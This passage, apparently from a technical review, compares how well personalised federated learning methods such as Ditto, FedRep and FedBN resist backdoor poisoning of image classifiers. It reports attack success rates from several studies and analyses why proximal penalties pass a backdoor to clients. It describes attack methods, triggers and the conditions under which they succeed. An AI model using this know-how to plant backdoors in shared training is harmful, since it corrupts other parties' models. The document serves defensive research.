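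Ditto's personalised models never affect its global model, so any improvement in ASR over FedAvg must be in the personalised models. *Lurking in the shadows* (2024) tested ten personalised methods and reported that older attacks often failed to backdoor the clients' own models, because training on clean local data erased the link between the trigger and the target label. Against pFedMe on CIFAR-100, all the older attacks had an ASR below 51%. A new attack designed for personalised methods reached 98.9%, so a low ASR in the personalised models may only mean that the attack was not designed to reach them.

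The difference between accuracy and ASR also matters for how clients set λ. Li and colleagues have each client choose λ from three candidates by checking accuracy on its own validation data, without assuming that the server knows who is malicious. They assume that clients have some idea of how strong the attack is and choose from smaller values when it is strong. This works well for the attacks in the paper. On Fashion MNIST, accuracy was within two points of that for the best single λ in every setting.

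A backdoor would barely change accuracy on these clients' clean validation images, so they would pick roughly the same λ as they would without an attack. On Fashion MNIST they would favour λ = 1 over 0.1, even though the smaller value would let less of the backdoor through.

### Adding a robust aggregator

Li and colleagues point out that Ditto can be combined with a robust aggregator. The server uses the aggregator to form the global model, and clients personalise as before. Li and colleagues tested Ditto with norm clipping on FEMNIST and with Multi-Krum on CelebA. Norm clipping shrinks any update larger than a threshold, here the median size of that round's updates. Multi-Krum averages only the updates most similar to one another.

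Combining Ditto with clipping or Multi-Krum often gave higher accuracy than Ditto or the defence alone. When 10% of FEMNIST clients used model replacement, Ditto scored 69.1%, clipping 79.5% and the two together 81.3%. At 15%, clipping alone fell to 6.0%, but Ditto with clipping reached 70.7%, about four points above Ditto alone. The largest gain was on CelebA with 80% of clients sending random updates, where adding Multi-Krum raised Ditto's accuracy from 70.8% to 88.5%. However, with 80% of FEMNIST clients training on random labels, clipping lowered Ditto's accuracy from 67.2% to 64.5%. The Multi-Krum results assume that the server is given the expected number of malicious clients.

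A robust aggregator could in principle lower the global model's ASR, and the global model would then pass less of the backdoor on to each client. But Li and colleagues again report gains in accuracy, not reductions in ASR. An aggregator that removes random or greatly enlarged updates may still accept a backdoored update of ordinary size. In 2023 Qin and colleagues found that Multi-Krum failed to stop a black-box backdoor in FedAvg. Ditto trains its global model the same way FedAvg does, so Multi-Krum would probably not have kept that backdoor out of Ditto's global model either.

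## Measured attack success against FedAvg and FedProx

Qin and colleagues (2023) and Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether personalisation keeps backdoors out by planting them and measuring the attack success rate (ASR) on clients' own models. Qin's team used black-box attacks, with FedAvg as the baseline. Fan's team used mostly white-box attacks and included FedProx. In both studies, FedRep had the lowest ASR and Ditto was about as vulnerable as the baseline. The studies disagree about FedBN, and two other papers contradict some of their results.

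### Black-box attacks, with FedAvg as the baseline

Qin and colleagues used one malicious client, which took part in every tenth round of a 1,000-round training run. On CIFAR-10, its poisoned images made up 0.55% of all training images.

The study's two datasets are non-IID in different ways. In FEMNIST, each of the 200 clients holds one person's handwriting, so clients differ in how their characters look. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, so clients differ in their mix of classes. They trained a small convolutional network on both datasets and a larger one, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10.

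The four triggers were a small grid in the corner of the image (BadNet), a faint cartoon picture laid over the whole image (Blended), a faint wave pattern (SIG), and naturally unusual images such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes (edge-case). The study comprised 600 experiments, and its results are averages over three random seeds.

FedRep kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 20% for the Blended trigger and below 10% for the other three. FedBN was second best on CIFAR-10, and with ResNet-18 it kept ASR below 20% for all four triggers. Fine-tuning, Ditto and FedEM did not improve on FedAvg. pFedMe did improve on FedAvg, but its ASR rose by 15% when clients trained for six passes over their data instead of three, so Qin and colleagues consider it vulnerable too. The attacks left clean accuracy unchanged under every method.

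For FedAvg and Ditto, the paper also gives exact ASRs on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Trigger | FedAvg | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | BadNet | 89.2% | 85.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Blended | 97.5% | 95.6% |
| Small network | BadNet | 76.5% | 71.2% |
| Small network | Blended | 76.7% | 76.8% |

Ditto's ASR is at most 5.3 points below FedAvg's. (Qin and colleagues write elsewhere that the Blended trigger exceeded 90% on both networks, which doesn't match the 76.7% here, so the figures for the small network are less certain.)

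One attacking client, taking part in one round out of ten, got FedAvg's ResNet-18 to assign the target label to almost every triggered image. FedBN and FedRep faced the same attack, so a weak attack can't explain their low attack success rates.

The study has no FedProx baseline, but FedAvg, which is FedProx with λ = 0, is a close substitute. The proximal term might have lowered the attack success rate somewhat.

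### White-box attacks, with FedProx in the comparison

Fan and colleagues made 10 of their 100 clients malicious. The server picked ten clients at random for each round, so each round included one malicious client on average, and about two-thirds of rounds included at least one. They split CIFAR-10 with the same Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and trained ResNet10, which is smaller than ResNet-18. They set λ = 0.1 for both Ditto and FedProx.

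The paper tests its own new attack alongside six earlier ones. ModRep uses model replacement to plant a backdoor. PGD-Bkd keeps the update close to the global model so that it looks ordinary. Neurotoxin changes the weights that honest clients change least, so that later rounds overwrite less of the backdoor. LF-Attack targets the layers that matter most for the backdoor. DBA and its extension, FCBA, divide the trigger between several malicious clients. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of each on CIFAR-10.

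| Attack | FedAvg | FedProx | Ditto | FedBN | FedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModRep | 63.8% | 37.6% | 70.0% | 27.5% | 23.4% |
| Neurotoxin | 80.5% | 71.3% | 69.0% | 59.5% | 28.4% |
| PGD-Bkd | 78.6% | 74.5% | 72.2% | 54.8% | 20.3% |
| DBA | 92.4% | 83.6% | 76.5% | 31.3% | 15.5% |
| FCBA | 97.3% | 88.9% | 79.2% | 37.9% | 16.9% |
| LF-Attack | 95.9% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 44.6% | 12.8% |
| Mean of the six | 84.8% | 73.6% | 74.3% | 42.6% | 19.6% |

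Fan and colleagues don't report means, so the bottom row is the average of the figures above it. Their FedBN and FedRep models trained without any attack had an ASR of 10% to 11%, so FedRep's mean is only about nine points above that of a clean model. This protection did not reduce clean accuracy, which averaged 81% for FedBN and 80% for FedRep during these attacks, compared with 77% for FedProx.

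Ditto and FedProx have almost the same mean ASR only because of one attack, ModRep, which reached 70.0% on Ditto and 37.6% on FedProx. Ditto had the lower ASR against the other five attacks, by 2 to 10 points. Without ModRep, the mean is 75.2% for Ditto and 80.8% for FedProx.

Ditto's small advantage over FedProx does not hold on CIFAR-100 or SVHN. On CIFAR-100, Ditto had a higher ASR than FedProx against all six attacks, though the means were close (55.2% and 52.8%). On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Ditto was again worse against all six, but by a wide margin (means of 82.5% and 64.4%). FedBN and FedRep had much lower means than either method, at 36.3% and 15.7% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% and 22.8% on SVHN.

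pFedMe is missing from these comparisons. Fan and colleagues tested it separately on CIFAR-10 with two of the attacks, and there it was more vulnerable than FedProx or Ditto. Neurotoxin reached 77.9% on pFedMe's personalised models and PGD-Bkd reached 80.2%. This conflicts with the results of Qin and colleagues, who found pFedMe the most resistant of the full-sharing methods.

The FedProx figures in the table are for the clients' locally trained copies, so they understate the risk to a client that uses the averaged model for predictions. In the separate test, FedProx's averaged model had an ASR of 94.1% under Neurotoxin and 93.4% under PGD-Bkd, about 20 points above the figures in the table and 21 to 25 points above Ditto's.

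These figures also don't show whether FedProx is safer than FedAvg. FedAvg has no personalised models, so its column may give attack success on either the averaged model or the clients' trained copies. If it gives the averaged model's results, the right comparison under Neurotoxin is 80.5% for FedAvg against 94.1% for FedProx, which would make FedProx more vulnerable.

### Two papers with different results

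In *You can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran black-box attacks on FedAvg, FedBN and FedPer, an older method related to FedRep. They used the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. FedPer resisted the attacks well, with an attack success rate of 14.4% on MNIST, but FedBN provided what they call "negligible defense".

Their FedPer result applies only loosely to FedRep. On CIFAR-10, each client kept five of its network's eleven layers private, whereas a FedRep client keeps only the final layer private. This could matter, because they found that sharing six layers rather than seven cut the ASR of older attacks by over 40%.

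*Lurking in the shadows* (2024) reports results for five older attacks on four datasets, again with 10 of 100 clients malicious. Three of the attacks, model replacement, PGD and Neurotoxin, also appear in the study by Fan and colleagues. The others are Sybil, in which malicious clients train on poisoned data, and CerP, which also adjusts the trigger to make the updates less conspicuous. FedProx is fine-tuned here, meaning that each client trains the global model further on its own data. The table gives the mean ASR over the five attacks. N-BaIoT contains network traffic records from internet-connected devices.

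| Dataset | FedProx, fine-tuned | pFedMe | Ditto | FedBN | FedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.4% | 20.4% | 37.2% | 39.4% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.6% | 71.6% | 63.6% | 49.4% | 50.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.4% | 41.4% | 80.5% | 71.4% | 67.6% |
| N-BaIoT | 80.0% | 71.2% | 83.9% | 77.5% | 59.5% |

None of the older attacks exceeded 64% success against these five methods on Fashion-MNIST, which fits the paper's general claim that such attacks struggle to get into personalised models. The claim fits the other datasets much less well. Four of the five attacks reached 85% to 97% against Ditto on CIFAR-100, and 92% to 99.9% on N-BaIoT.

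Ditto again looks no safer than FedProx with local fine-tuning. Its ASR was higher in 16 of the 20 combinations of attack and dataset. Adding the three datasets that Fan and colleagues tested raises the count to 29 of 38. These comparisons aren't independent, since they reuse the same datasets and similar attacks, but they all come from white-box studies with the same share of malicious clients, and most of them agree.

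FedRep was much less robust than in the other studies. On CIFAR-10, its mean ASR over all five attacks was about level with that of fine-tuned FedProx, but only because model replacement almost always failed against FedRep. Over the other four attacks, its mean ASR was about 60%, compared with 53% for FedProx.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, FedBN's clean accuracy and ASR both match those of fine-tuned FedAvg to the last digit in seven of ten cases. Separately trained methods would normally differ a little, and the paper gives standard deviations of 0.6% to 5% for these results. A plausible explanation is that FedBN worked just like FedAvg with fine-tuning in most of these runs, perhaps because of how the researchers implemented it. This is an inference from the numbers, but it is a good reason not to rely on the FedBN column as evidence about private BN layers.

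### Why the FedBN results differ

The other three studies all tested FedBN on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, but their results range from strong protection to almost none.

| Study | Malicious share of all updates | Attack | Network | FedBN's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 1% | Black-box | ResNet-18 | Below 20% |
| Fan and colleagues | 10% | Mostly white-box | ResNet10 | 27.5% to 59.5% |
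| Ye and colleagues | 40%, starting once accuracy has levelled off | Black-box | VGG11 | Little better than FedAvg's |

The share of malicious updates is the best-supported explanation for the gap between the two studies. Fan and colleagues repeated their Neurotoxin test with one malicious client instead of ten, so the server picked a malicious client once every ten rounds on average, as often as the attacker took part in the study by Qin and colleagues. FedBN's ASR dropped by "nearly 50%" from 59.5%. The new figure was about 30% if that means half, or about 10%, the level of a clean model, if it means 50 percentage points. The second reading seems more likely, since Fan and colleagues describe a fall from 92.1% to 68.4% in a similar test as about 20%. Under either reading, most of the gap disappears.

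But infrequent attacks can still be strong against some methods. With the same share of malicious updates, the Blended trigger reached 97.5% attack success on FedAvg. Private BN layers may therefore raise the number of malicious updates an attacker needs rather than block the backdoor. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested the Blended attack on FedBN with both one and ten malicious clients.

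The type of attack also affects the ASR. In the 2025 tests, which used the same number of malicious clients each time, the ASR on FedBN ranged from 27.5% for ModRep to 59.5% for Neurotoxin. DBA and FCBA, which reached 31.3% and 37.9%, are the closest to black-box attacks because their malicious clients differ from benign ones mainly in their training data. These figures are nearer to the 2023 results than Neurotoxin's, but still above 20%, so a white-box attacker's extra control probably explains only part of the gap.

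The choice of network doesn't explain the difference between the two studies' FedBN results. When Fan and colleagues replaced ResNet-10 with ResNet-18, which the 2023 study used, Neurotoxin's attack success rate on FedBN was 60.6%, about the same as with ResNet-10. Both studies scored the clients' own models, so the choice of model to score can't explain the difference either.

Local training settings are harder to rule out. FedBN clients with ResNet-18 made two passes over their data per round in the 2023 study and about one in the 2025 study. Fan and colleagues found that more local training slightly raises the ASR, so the extra pass should have made FedBN look worse in 2023, not better. The learning rate was also higher in 2023 (0.5 instead of 0.1), and neither study tested whether it affects FedBN's protection.

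Ye and colleagues may have got their FedBN result simply because their networks had no BN layers. They describe the networks as stacks of convolutional and fully connected layers and mention no BN layers. Without BN layers, FedBN is identical to FedAvg and would offer no protection against any attack, so their figure is weak evidence against FedBN unless the networks did have them. Their attack was also far heavier than in the other studies, with two of the five clients in each round malicious, and this might overwhelm FedBN by itself.

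All three studies split CIFAR-10 in a similar way, and their results may not apply to clients with more similar data. With IID data, Fan and colleagues measured a Neurotoxin ASR of 92.1% on FedBN and 95.3% on FedRep with ten malicious clients, and 68.4% and 75.3% with one. Qin and colleagues also found that FedBN lost its protection against the Blended trigger on ResNet-18 when the data was IID. They still found the partial-sharing methods more resistant overall, which conflicts with the later result for FedRep. The difference between black-box and white-box attacks may explain this conflict, but neither study ran both kinds on IID data.

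However, skewed data doesn't guarantee a low ASR. *Lurking in the shadows* used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 for both Fashion-MNIST and N-BaIoT. The older attacks did worst on Fashion-MNIST and, for most of the methods, best on N-BaIoT.

### Why FedRep and pFedMe vary too

The results from Fan and colleagues and *Lurking in the shadows* are most comparable for Neurotoxin on CIFAR-10. Both studies used 100 clients, ten of them malicious, with ten clients per round and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5.

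| Method | Fan and colleagues | *Lurking in the shadows* |
|---|---|---|
| FedProx, after local training | 71.3% | 56.6% |
| pFedMe | 77.9% | 83.5% |
| Ditto | 69.0% | 60.0% |
| FedBN | 59.5% | 52.7% |
| FedRep | 28.4% | 55.9% |

Most methods' ASRs differ by less than 15 points between the two papers, but FedRep's is almost twice as high in the 2024 paper, possibly because of the network used. When Fan and colleagues used larger networks, Neurotoxin's ASR on FedRep rose from 28.4% with ResNet-10 to 45.2% with ResNet-18 and 46.5% with ResNet-34. It was 50.6% with a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger image collection. *Lurking in the shadows* specifies only "ResNet", but its FedRep clients reached about 92% clean accuracy under this attack, compared with 80% in the 2025 study, so its network was probably larger or better trained.

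Larger networks don't help every attack equally. LF-Attack's attack success rate (ASR) on FedRep stayed between 12.8% and 15.9% with all three ResNets. In 2023, Qin and colleagues also measured an ASR below 20% for FedRep on ResNet-18, with far fewer malicious updates and no white-box control.

A white-box attacker's extra control isn't always necessary, though. In *Lurking in the shadows*, the Sybil attack, whose malicious clients do little more than train on poisoned data, reached 59.8% success on FedRep on CIFAR-10. DBA, which is similar in this respect, reached only 15.5% in the 2025 study with the same share of malicious clients. The two studies used different triggers, networks and training settings, and their results don't show which mattered most.

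pFedMe's ranking changes even more. It was the most resistant full-sharing method in 2023 and the least resistant of three in 2025. In the 2024 paper, it had the lowest mean ASR of the five methods on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100 but the highest on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy without an attack was also much lower than Ditto's (62.2% compared with 78.0%). Its models had learned less about ordinary images, and they may have picked up less of the backdoor for the same reason.

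The settings could also account for much of this variation. A pFedMe user has to choose λ, the server's β and the number of steps for finding the personalised model, as well as the usual learning rate and number of passes. In tests by Qin and colleagues, doubling the number of passes alone raised the ASR by 15%, so a low ASR for pFedMe is stronger evidence about the configuration tested than about the method.

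## How proximal regularisation passes a backdoor on

In the one-weight example, a penalty with λ = 0.1 let only about 9% of an attacker's shift through to a client's own model. Yet Qin and colleagues measured attack success rates (ASRs) of 71% to 96% on Ditto in 2023 with the same λ, and Fan and colleagues measured 69% to 79% in 2025. The 9% figure depends on the client's own data holding the weight firmly near its best value, which they often don't do for the weights that a backdoor uses.

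### Weights that clean data leave free

Let $v$ be one weight in a client's personalised model and $w$ the same weight in the global model. Suppose the client's error on its clean data is $\frac{a}{2}(v-v^*)^2$. Here $v^*$ is the value that suits the data best, and the curvature $a$ sets how steeply the error rises as $v$ moves away from it. A Ditto client then minimises

$$\frac{a}{2}(v-v^*)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}(v-w)^2$$

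The derivative is $a(v-v^*)+\lambda(v-w)$, which is zero at

$$v = \frac{a\,v^* + \lambda w}{a+\lambda}$$

If an attacker shifts $w$ by δ, the client's weight therefore shifts by

$$\frac{\lambda}{a+\lambda}\,\delta$$

The earlier example had $a=1$. The table shows the share of the shift that reaches the client at lower curvatures.

| Curvature $a$ | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
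| 0.1 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

When $a=0$, the client's weight converges to the global weight for any λ > 0, however small. This case matters for a trigger the client has never seen. If a filter responds only to a small grid that appears in none of the client's images, changing that filter has no effect on the client's clean error. Training on clean data therefore doesn't move the weight, and only the penalty does.

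The same holds for a whole network close to a minimum of the clean error. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that error, a shift δ in the global weights moves the client's weights by $\lambda(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta$. Each direction in which the weights can move has its own curvature, and the one-weight formula applies to each separately. A client's 500 images can't determine the millions of weights in ResNet-18, so many directions have almost no curvature.

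A backdoor also depends on these directions, because it must leave ordinary predictions almost unchanged. The penalty therefore best protects the weights that are least useful to a backdoor.

A 2023 fine-tuning experiment by Qin and colleagues fits this account. Clients took a backdoored model, trained on CIFAR-10 with the small network, and trained it further on their own clean data with no penalty. The ASR was unchanged even after 50 passes over the data. Likewise, in the one-weight model, a weight with $a=0$ that starts at the attacker's value stays there when λ = 0. Qin and colleagues instead suggest that each client has too few clean examples to purify the model, but having few examples also leaves many directions without curvature.

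### A smaller λ mostly delays the transfer

The formula above gives the weight's final position, but clients take a limited number of training steps. With $a=0$, each step of size η moves the client's weight a fraction ηλ of the remaining way to the global weight. If $w$ stays fixed, the share of the attacker's shift that has carried over after $t$ steps is

$$1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t$$

Fan and colleagues used a step size of 0.1 and 15 steps per round. A client took part in about one round in ten, so it made roughly 150 steps in 100 rounds and 1,500 over the full 1,000 rounds. At that step size, the shares are:

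| Steps | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (one round of taking part) | 14% | 1.5% |
| 150 | 78% | 14% |
| 1,500 | Almost 100% | 78% |

Cutting λ to a tenth makes the transfer take about ten times as long. The difference is large after 150 steps, but by the end of training the smaller λ has transferred as much as the larger one had after 150 steps. This example only illustrates why a smaller λ delays a backdoor. In a real run, the global weights keep moving and few directions have a curvature of exactly zero. The ASR also isn't proportional to the shift, because an image's predicted class changes only when the target label's score exceeds all the others.

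Qin and colleagues tested this choice by running the Blended attack on Ditto with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, on CIFAR-10 with both of their networks. The smaller λ lowered the ASR only slightly, which is roughly what the one-weight model predicts for a run of this length. Their Ditto clients made two passes over about 500 images each time they took part, which came to around 3,200 steps over the whole run. If the personalised models trained for that long, they would have taken on about 96% of a fixed shift by the end with λ = 0.01, and practically all of it with λ = 0.1.

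The smaller λ also made Ditto's clean accuracy improve much more slowly. Qin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and it has the same cause as the delay in the backdoor. A client with few pictures of trucks learns about trucks mainly from the global model, through weights that its own data barely constrain. The penalty transfers this useful knowledge and the backdoor at the same speed, which λ sets, so λ can't block the backdoor without also blocking the knowledge.

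How much a low λ helps therefore depends on how long the backdoor stays in the global model. Suppose it stays for 150 of the client's steps and then disappears. With λ = 0.1, the client's weight moves 78% of the way to the attacker's value, and with λ = 0.01 only 14%. But the client also relies on the penalty to pull the weight back, since its clean data have no effect on the weight when $a=0$. After another 150 steps, 17% of the shift remains with the larger λ and 12% with the smaller one. The smaller λ keeps the peak shift low during a short attack but takes much longer to reverse it. Against an attacker who takes part throughout training, as in both studies, a smaller λ mainly delays the backdoor.

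These results are hard to reconcile with the claim by Qin and colleagues that robustness rises with the degree of personalisation, if λ measures that degree. Making Ditto's penalty ten times weaker changed the ASR much less than switching to FedRep did. A method's degree of personalisation may matter less than whether clean data determine the private weights.

### Removing and reweighting the penalty

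Fan and colleagues removed the penalty from FedProx, Ditto and pFedMe. They also tried a third version, in which the penalty pulls hardest on the weights that matter most for triggered images. They found these weights by measuring how much the global model's error on triggered images changes with each weight. The first column of the table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 for the global model with the ordinary penalty, and the other three give it for the personalised models.

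| Attack and method | Global model | Ordinary penalty | No penalty | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin, FedProx | 94.1% | 71.3% | 14.0% | 90.5% |
| Neurotoxin, Ditto | 95.0% | 69.0% | 10.2% | 93.2% |
| Neurotoxin, pFedMe | 90.3% | 77.9% | 10.9% | 89.1% |
| PGD-Bkd, FedProx | 93.4% | 74.5% | 10.5% | 88.9% |
| PGD-Bkd, Ditto | 92.5% | 72.2% | 10.6% | 90.8% |
| PGD-Bkd, pFedMe | 93.2% | 80.2% | 11.6% | 90.3% |

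Without the penalty, the personalised models had an ASR close to a clean model's. The global models stayed backdoored in all three versions, with an ASR of at least 90%, so the change affected only how much of the backdoor reached the clients' own models.

Fan and colleagues conclude from the middle columns that the penalty helps to transfer a backdoor but is "not entirely sufficient". This fairly describes the gap of 12 to 26 points between the global and personalised models. For a client deciding whether to rely on Ditto, though, it matters more that a penalty with no special weighting still produced an ASR of about 70%.

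The weighted penalty helps to explain the gap. Pulling harder on the weights that the backdoor uses raised the ASR by 10 to 24 points, so clean training must have constrained those weights to some extent, probably because the backdoor shares weights with ordinary features. Without any such constraint, the one-weight model would predict almost complete transfer after 1,500 steps at λ = 0.1, and the stronger pull would have made little difference. The global model also changes from round to round, so a personalised model that updates about once every ten rounds is always somewhat behind it.

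An attacker can't use the weighted penalty because benign clients choose their own training loss. Fan and colleagues call such measures impractical for this reason. A defender might want the opposite weighting, with a weak pull on the weights that a trigger uses, but can't identify those weights without knowing the trigger.

Ditto might pass on less of a backdoor if its penalty were weighted by Fisher information, which measures how much a model's predictions depend on each weight. If clients calculated this on clean images, the penalty would pull only weakly on weights that ordinary predictions barely depend on, which could include many of the weights behind a backdoor. Li and colleagues tested this version in 2021 and found that it performed no better than the plain squared penalty and took noticeably more computation. They didn't measure ASR, so whether it would block a backdoor is unknown.

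### Why FedProx without its penalty didn't behave like FedAvg

One figure in the table looks wrong. FedProx without its penalty is FedAvg, as Li and colleagues point out when they compare FedProx with Ditto. But Fan and colleagues report an ASR of 80.5% for FedAvg and only 14.0% for FedProx without the penalty, both under Neurotoxin on the same dataset.

The most likely explanation is that their FedProx clients kept a separate personalised model, as Ditto clients do. Removing the penalty would then remove the only link between this model and the global one, so each client would train alone on clean data, as in Ditto at λ = 0.

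Several details of the paper support this explanation:

- **The training procedure.** In the algorithm that Fan and colleagues give, a client first trains the global model on its own data without any penalty. It then trains the personalised model "with the predefined PFL method" (PFL is personalised federated learning) and returns only the global model to the server. The description of the experiments also has each client training both a local and a personalised model.
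- **The running time.** Without an attack, local training took 0.453 seconds for FedProx and 0.451 for Ditto, which trains two models. It took 0.211 seconds for SCAFFOLD, a method that corrects each client's updates but trains only one model. A proximal term alone is unlikely to double the time.
- **The results without a penalty.** If all three methods reduce to local training, they should give nearly the same ASR. The six figures lie between 10.2% and 14.0%.
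- **The effect of brief clean training.** In a separate test of FedBN by Fan and colleagues, 15 steps of fine-tuning on clean data lowered Neurotoxin's ASR from 59.5% to 40.0%. If FedProx's personalised model had been a fresh copy of the global model each round, those 15 steps would have had to lower the ASR from 92.4% to 14.0%.

The FedAvg figures are also consistent with this. Ditto trains its global model exactly as FedAvg does, and that model had an ASR of 95.0% under Neurotoxin and 92.5% under PGD-Bkd. FedAvg's reported figures are about 14 points lower in both cases. They were probably measured on copies that clients had trained on clean data for one more round. A client's copy under true FedProx with no penalty should give a similar result.

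If FedProx and Ditto both used a separate personalised model with λ = 0.1, and the same procedure for the global model, their ASRs should have been similar under every attack. They were similar under Neurotoxin and PGD-Bkd, but ModRep reached 70.0% on Ditto and only 37.6% on FedProx. Either the two implementations differ in some other way, or the results vary a lot between runs. The code Fan and colleagues have published could show which explanation is right.

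Removing the penalty is bound to protect a separate personalised model, because nothing from the attacker can then reach it. The result confirms that the backdoor reaches Ditto's personalised model through the penalty, but it gives no reason to set λ to zero in FedProx. A real FedProx client has no second model, so without the penalty it would end up with FedAvg's backdoored average. Fan and colleagues also report no clean accuracy for the version without the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy clients lose by training alone.

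It also means that their FedProx figures may not measure the effect of FedProx's own proximal term. In their algorithm, the penalty acts on the personalised model and does not affect the update the client sends. The global model would then be a FedAvg model, and the "personalised FedProx" would be closely related to Ditto. *PFLlib* (2023), a library of federated learning methods, separates the methods more clearly. It lists FedProx among traditional methods and only pFedMe and Ditto under personalised methods based on regularisation.

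### Why pFedMe looks safe in one study and not in another

pFedMe was the most resistant full-sharing method in the 2023 tests and the least resistant of three in the 2025 tests. Qin and colleagues attribute its good result to how rarely it updates the global model. In their version, a client trains its personalised model for a whole pass over its data before it moves its copy of the global model. A Ditto client updates its copy after every batch. The attacker's client therefore has fewer chances to write the backdoor into the weights it sends.

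Their settings show how much this could matter. For ResNet-18 they used λ = 0.5, a learning rate of 0.5 and three passes per round. If that learning rate also applies to the copy, each update moves it a quarter of the way towards the personalised model. If the personalised model stayed fixed, three updates would cover 58% of the distance and six would cover 82%. For the small network, with a learning rate of 0.1, three updates would cover 14% and six would cover 26%.

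Qin and colleagues report that the Blended attack's ASR rose 15% when they doubled the passes from three to six. This supports their explanation but doesn't isolate the cause, because doubling the passes also doubled every client's training. Fan and colleagues later found that more local training slightly raised the ASR for FedBN and FedRep too, so part of the increase may not come from pFedMe's update schedule. A better test would change how often clients update the copy while keeping total training the same.

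On the victim's side, pFedMe's settings offered little protection. In the 2023 CIFAR-10 tests, its penalty was five times as strong as Ditto's (λ = 0.5 instead of 0.1), and its learning rate for ResNet-18 was also five times as high. Each step would therefore close about 25% of the gap to the reference model in directions without curvature, compared with 1% for Ditto. A pFedMe client should pick up a backdoor quickly once it is in the global model, so any resistance must come mostly from the earlier stage, when the attacker tries to get it there.

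The 2025 attackers probably didn't face that obstacle, because in the procedure Fan and colleagues describe, a malicious client trains the global model directly on poisoned data, whichever personalised method the clients use. Their test without the penalty supports this. In the original pFedMe, λ also multiplies the step that moves the client's copy, so setting λ to zero everywhere would stop the global model from learning anything. Yet their pFedMe global model still reached an ASR of 90.1% under Neurotoxin without the penalty, so something other than that step must have trained it.

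With the obstacle gone, the results mainly show how well pFedMe protects a client from a backdoored global model. The ASR of pFedMe's personalised models was only 12 to 13 points below the global model's, compared with 20 to 26 points for Ditto. A stronger pull towards the global model would produce this smaller gap, but Fan and colleagues give a λ value (0.1) only for Ditto and FedProx.

These differences can explain pFedMe's opposite rankings in the two studies. A black-box attacker with one client has to work through pFedMe's slow updates, while a white-box attacker can skip them and then benefits from the close tie between the global and personalised models. The differences can't explain why pFedMe's ranking also changed between datasets in *Lurking in the shadows*, where the attacks stayed the same. The more likely reason for that change is pFedMe's low clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

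## Why a private classifier head blocks most attacks

A Ditto client keeps a whole private model and a FedRep client keeps only a private head, yet FedRep kept backdoors out far better in both the 2023 and the 2025 tests. Qin and colleagues offered an explanation in 2023. It rests on three premises:

1. The shared encoder learns to recognise the trigger.
2. A benign client's head never trains on triggered images.
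3. A head that never trains on triggered images doesn't link the trigger to the target label.

If all three hold, the encoder on a benign client responds to the trigger, but this response doesn't change the head's prediction.

For any artificial trigger, the second premise follows from FedRep's design. It doesn't follow for triggers built from natural features, because benign clients' own images contain those features. The other two premises are claims about what networks learn, so they need evidence.

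### Whether the encoder learns the trigger

FedRep trains the head and the encoder in turn, and this alone might have stopped the encoder from learning the trigger. To test this, Qin and colleagues used ResNet-18 encoders that FedRep had trained on CIFAR-10 during the BadNet and Blended attacks. They computed the features of training images from the attacker's client and four randomly chosen benign clients, then plotted them with t-SNE, which places images with similar features close together. Most of the triggered images formed a single cluster. Qin and colleagues concluded that the encoder had learned the trigger and that FedRep's resistance must come from the heads.

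The plot is weaker evidence than it looks. Triggered images share a visible pattern, so they might cluster to some extent even in an encoder trained without the attack, and Qin and colleagues show no plot of such an encoder for comparison. The label a benign head would give them also depends on how close they lie to ordinary images of the target class, not just on whether they cluster.

Fan and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2025. They froze the shared layers of attacked FedRep and FedBN models and trained the private layers for 15 steps on a mixture of clean and triggered images. No real attacker could do this, because it deliberately breaks the second premise. But if the shared layers already respond to the trigger, the private layers should need very little training to link it to the target label. As a control, they tuned models that had never been attacked. The table gives the ASRs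 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Method | Attacked model | Attacked model, private layers tuned | Never-attacked model, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | FedRep | 28.4% | 98.7% | 10.5% |
| Neurotoxin | FedBN | 59.5% | 96.9% | 10.7% |
| PGD-Bkd | FedRep | 20.3% | 96.0% | 11.1% |
| PGD-Bkd | FedBN | 54.8% | 98.0% | 10.1% |

Fifteen training steps on the head raised FedRep's attack success rate from 28.4% to 98.7%. The attacked encoder evidently held nearly everything the backdoor needed except the link to the target label. The same was true of FedBN, except for its private BN layers.

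Fan and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of the images they used to tune the never-attacked models, and the value of this control depends on which is correct. In the main text, they write that they tuned these models "similarly" to the attacked ones, which would mean with triggered images. In the appendix, they describe the control as training "solely on clean data". If they used triggered images, 15 steps were too few to create a backdoor from nothing, so the attacked models must already have contained most of it. If they used only clean images, a clean model would have stayed near 10% anyway, and the control rules nothing out. The first reading is more likely, because they added the control to check that the private layers hadn't simply learned the backdoor during tuning, and that check requires triggered images.

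### What a clean head does with a new feature

The third premise is about the head's weights. A head computes the score of class $c$ from the features $h$ as $w_c \cdot h + b_c$. When it trains on an image with the usual classification loss, the gradient for the weight that links feature $j$ to class $c$ is

$$(p_c - y_c)\,h_j$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If feature $j$ is zero on all of a client's clean images, this gradient is always zero and the weight keeps its starting value. Training on clean data therefore neither creates nor removes a link between such a feature and any label.

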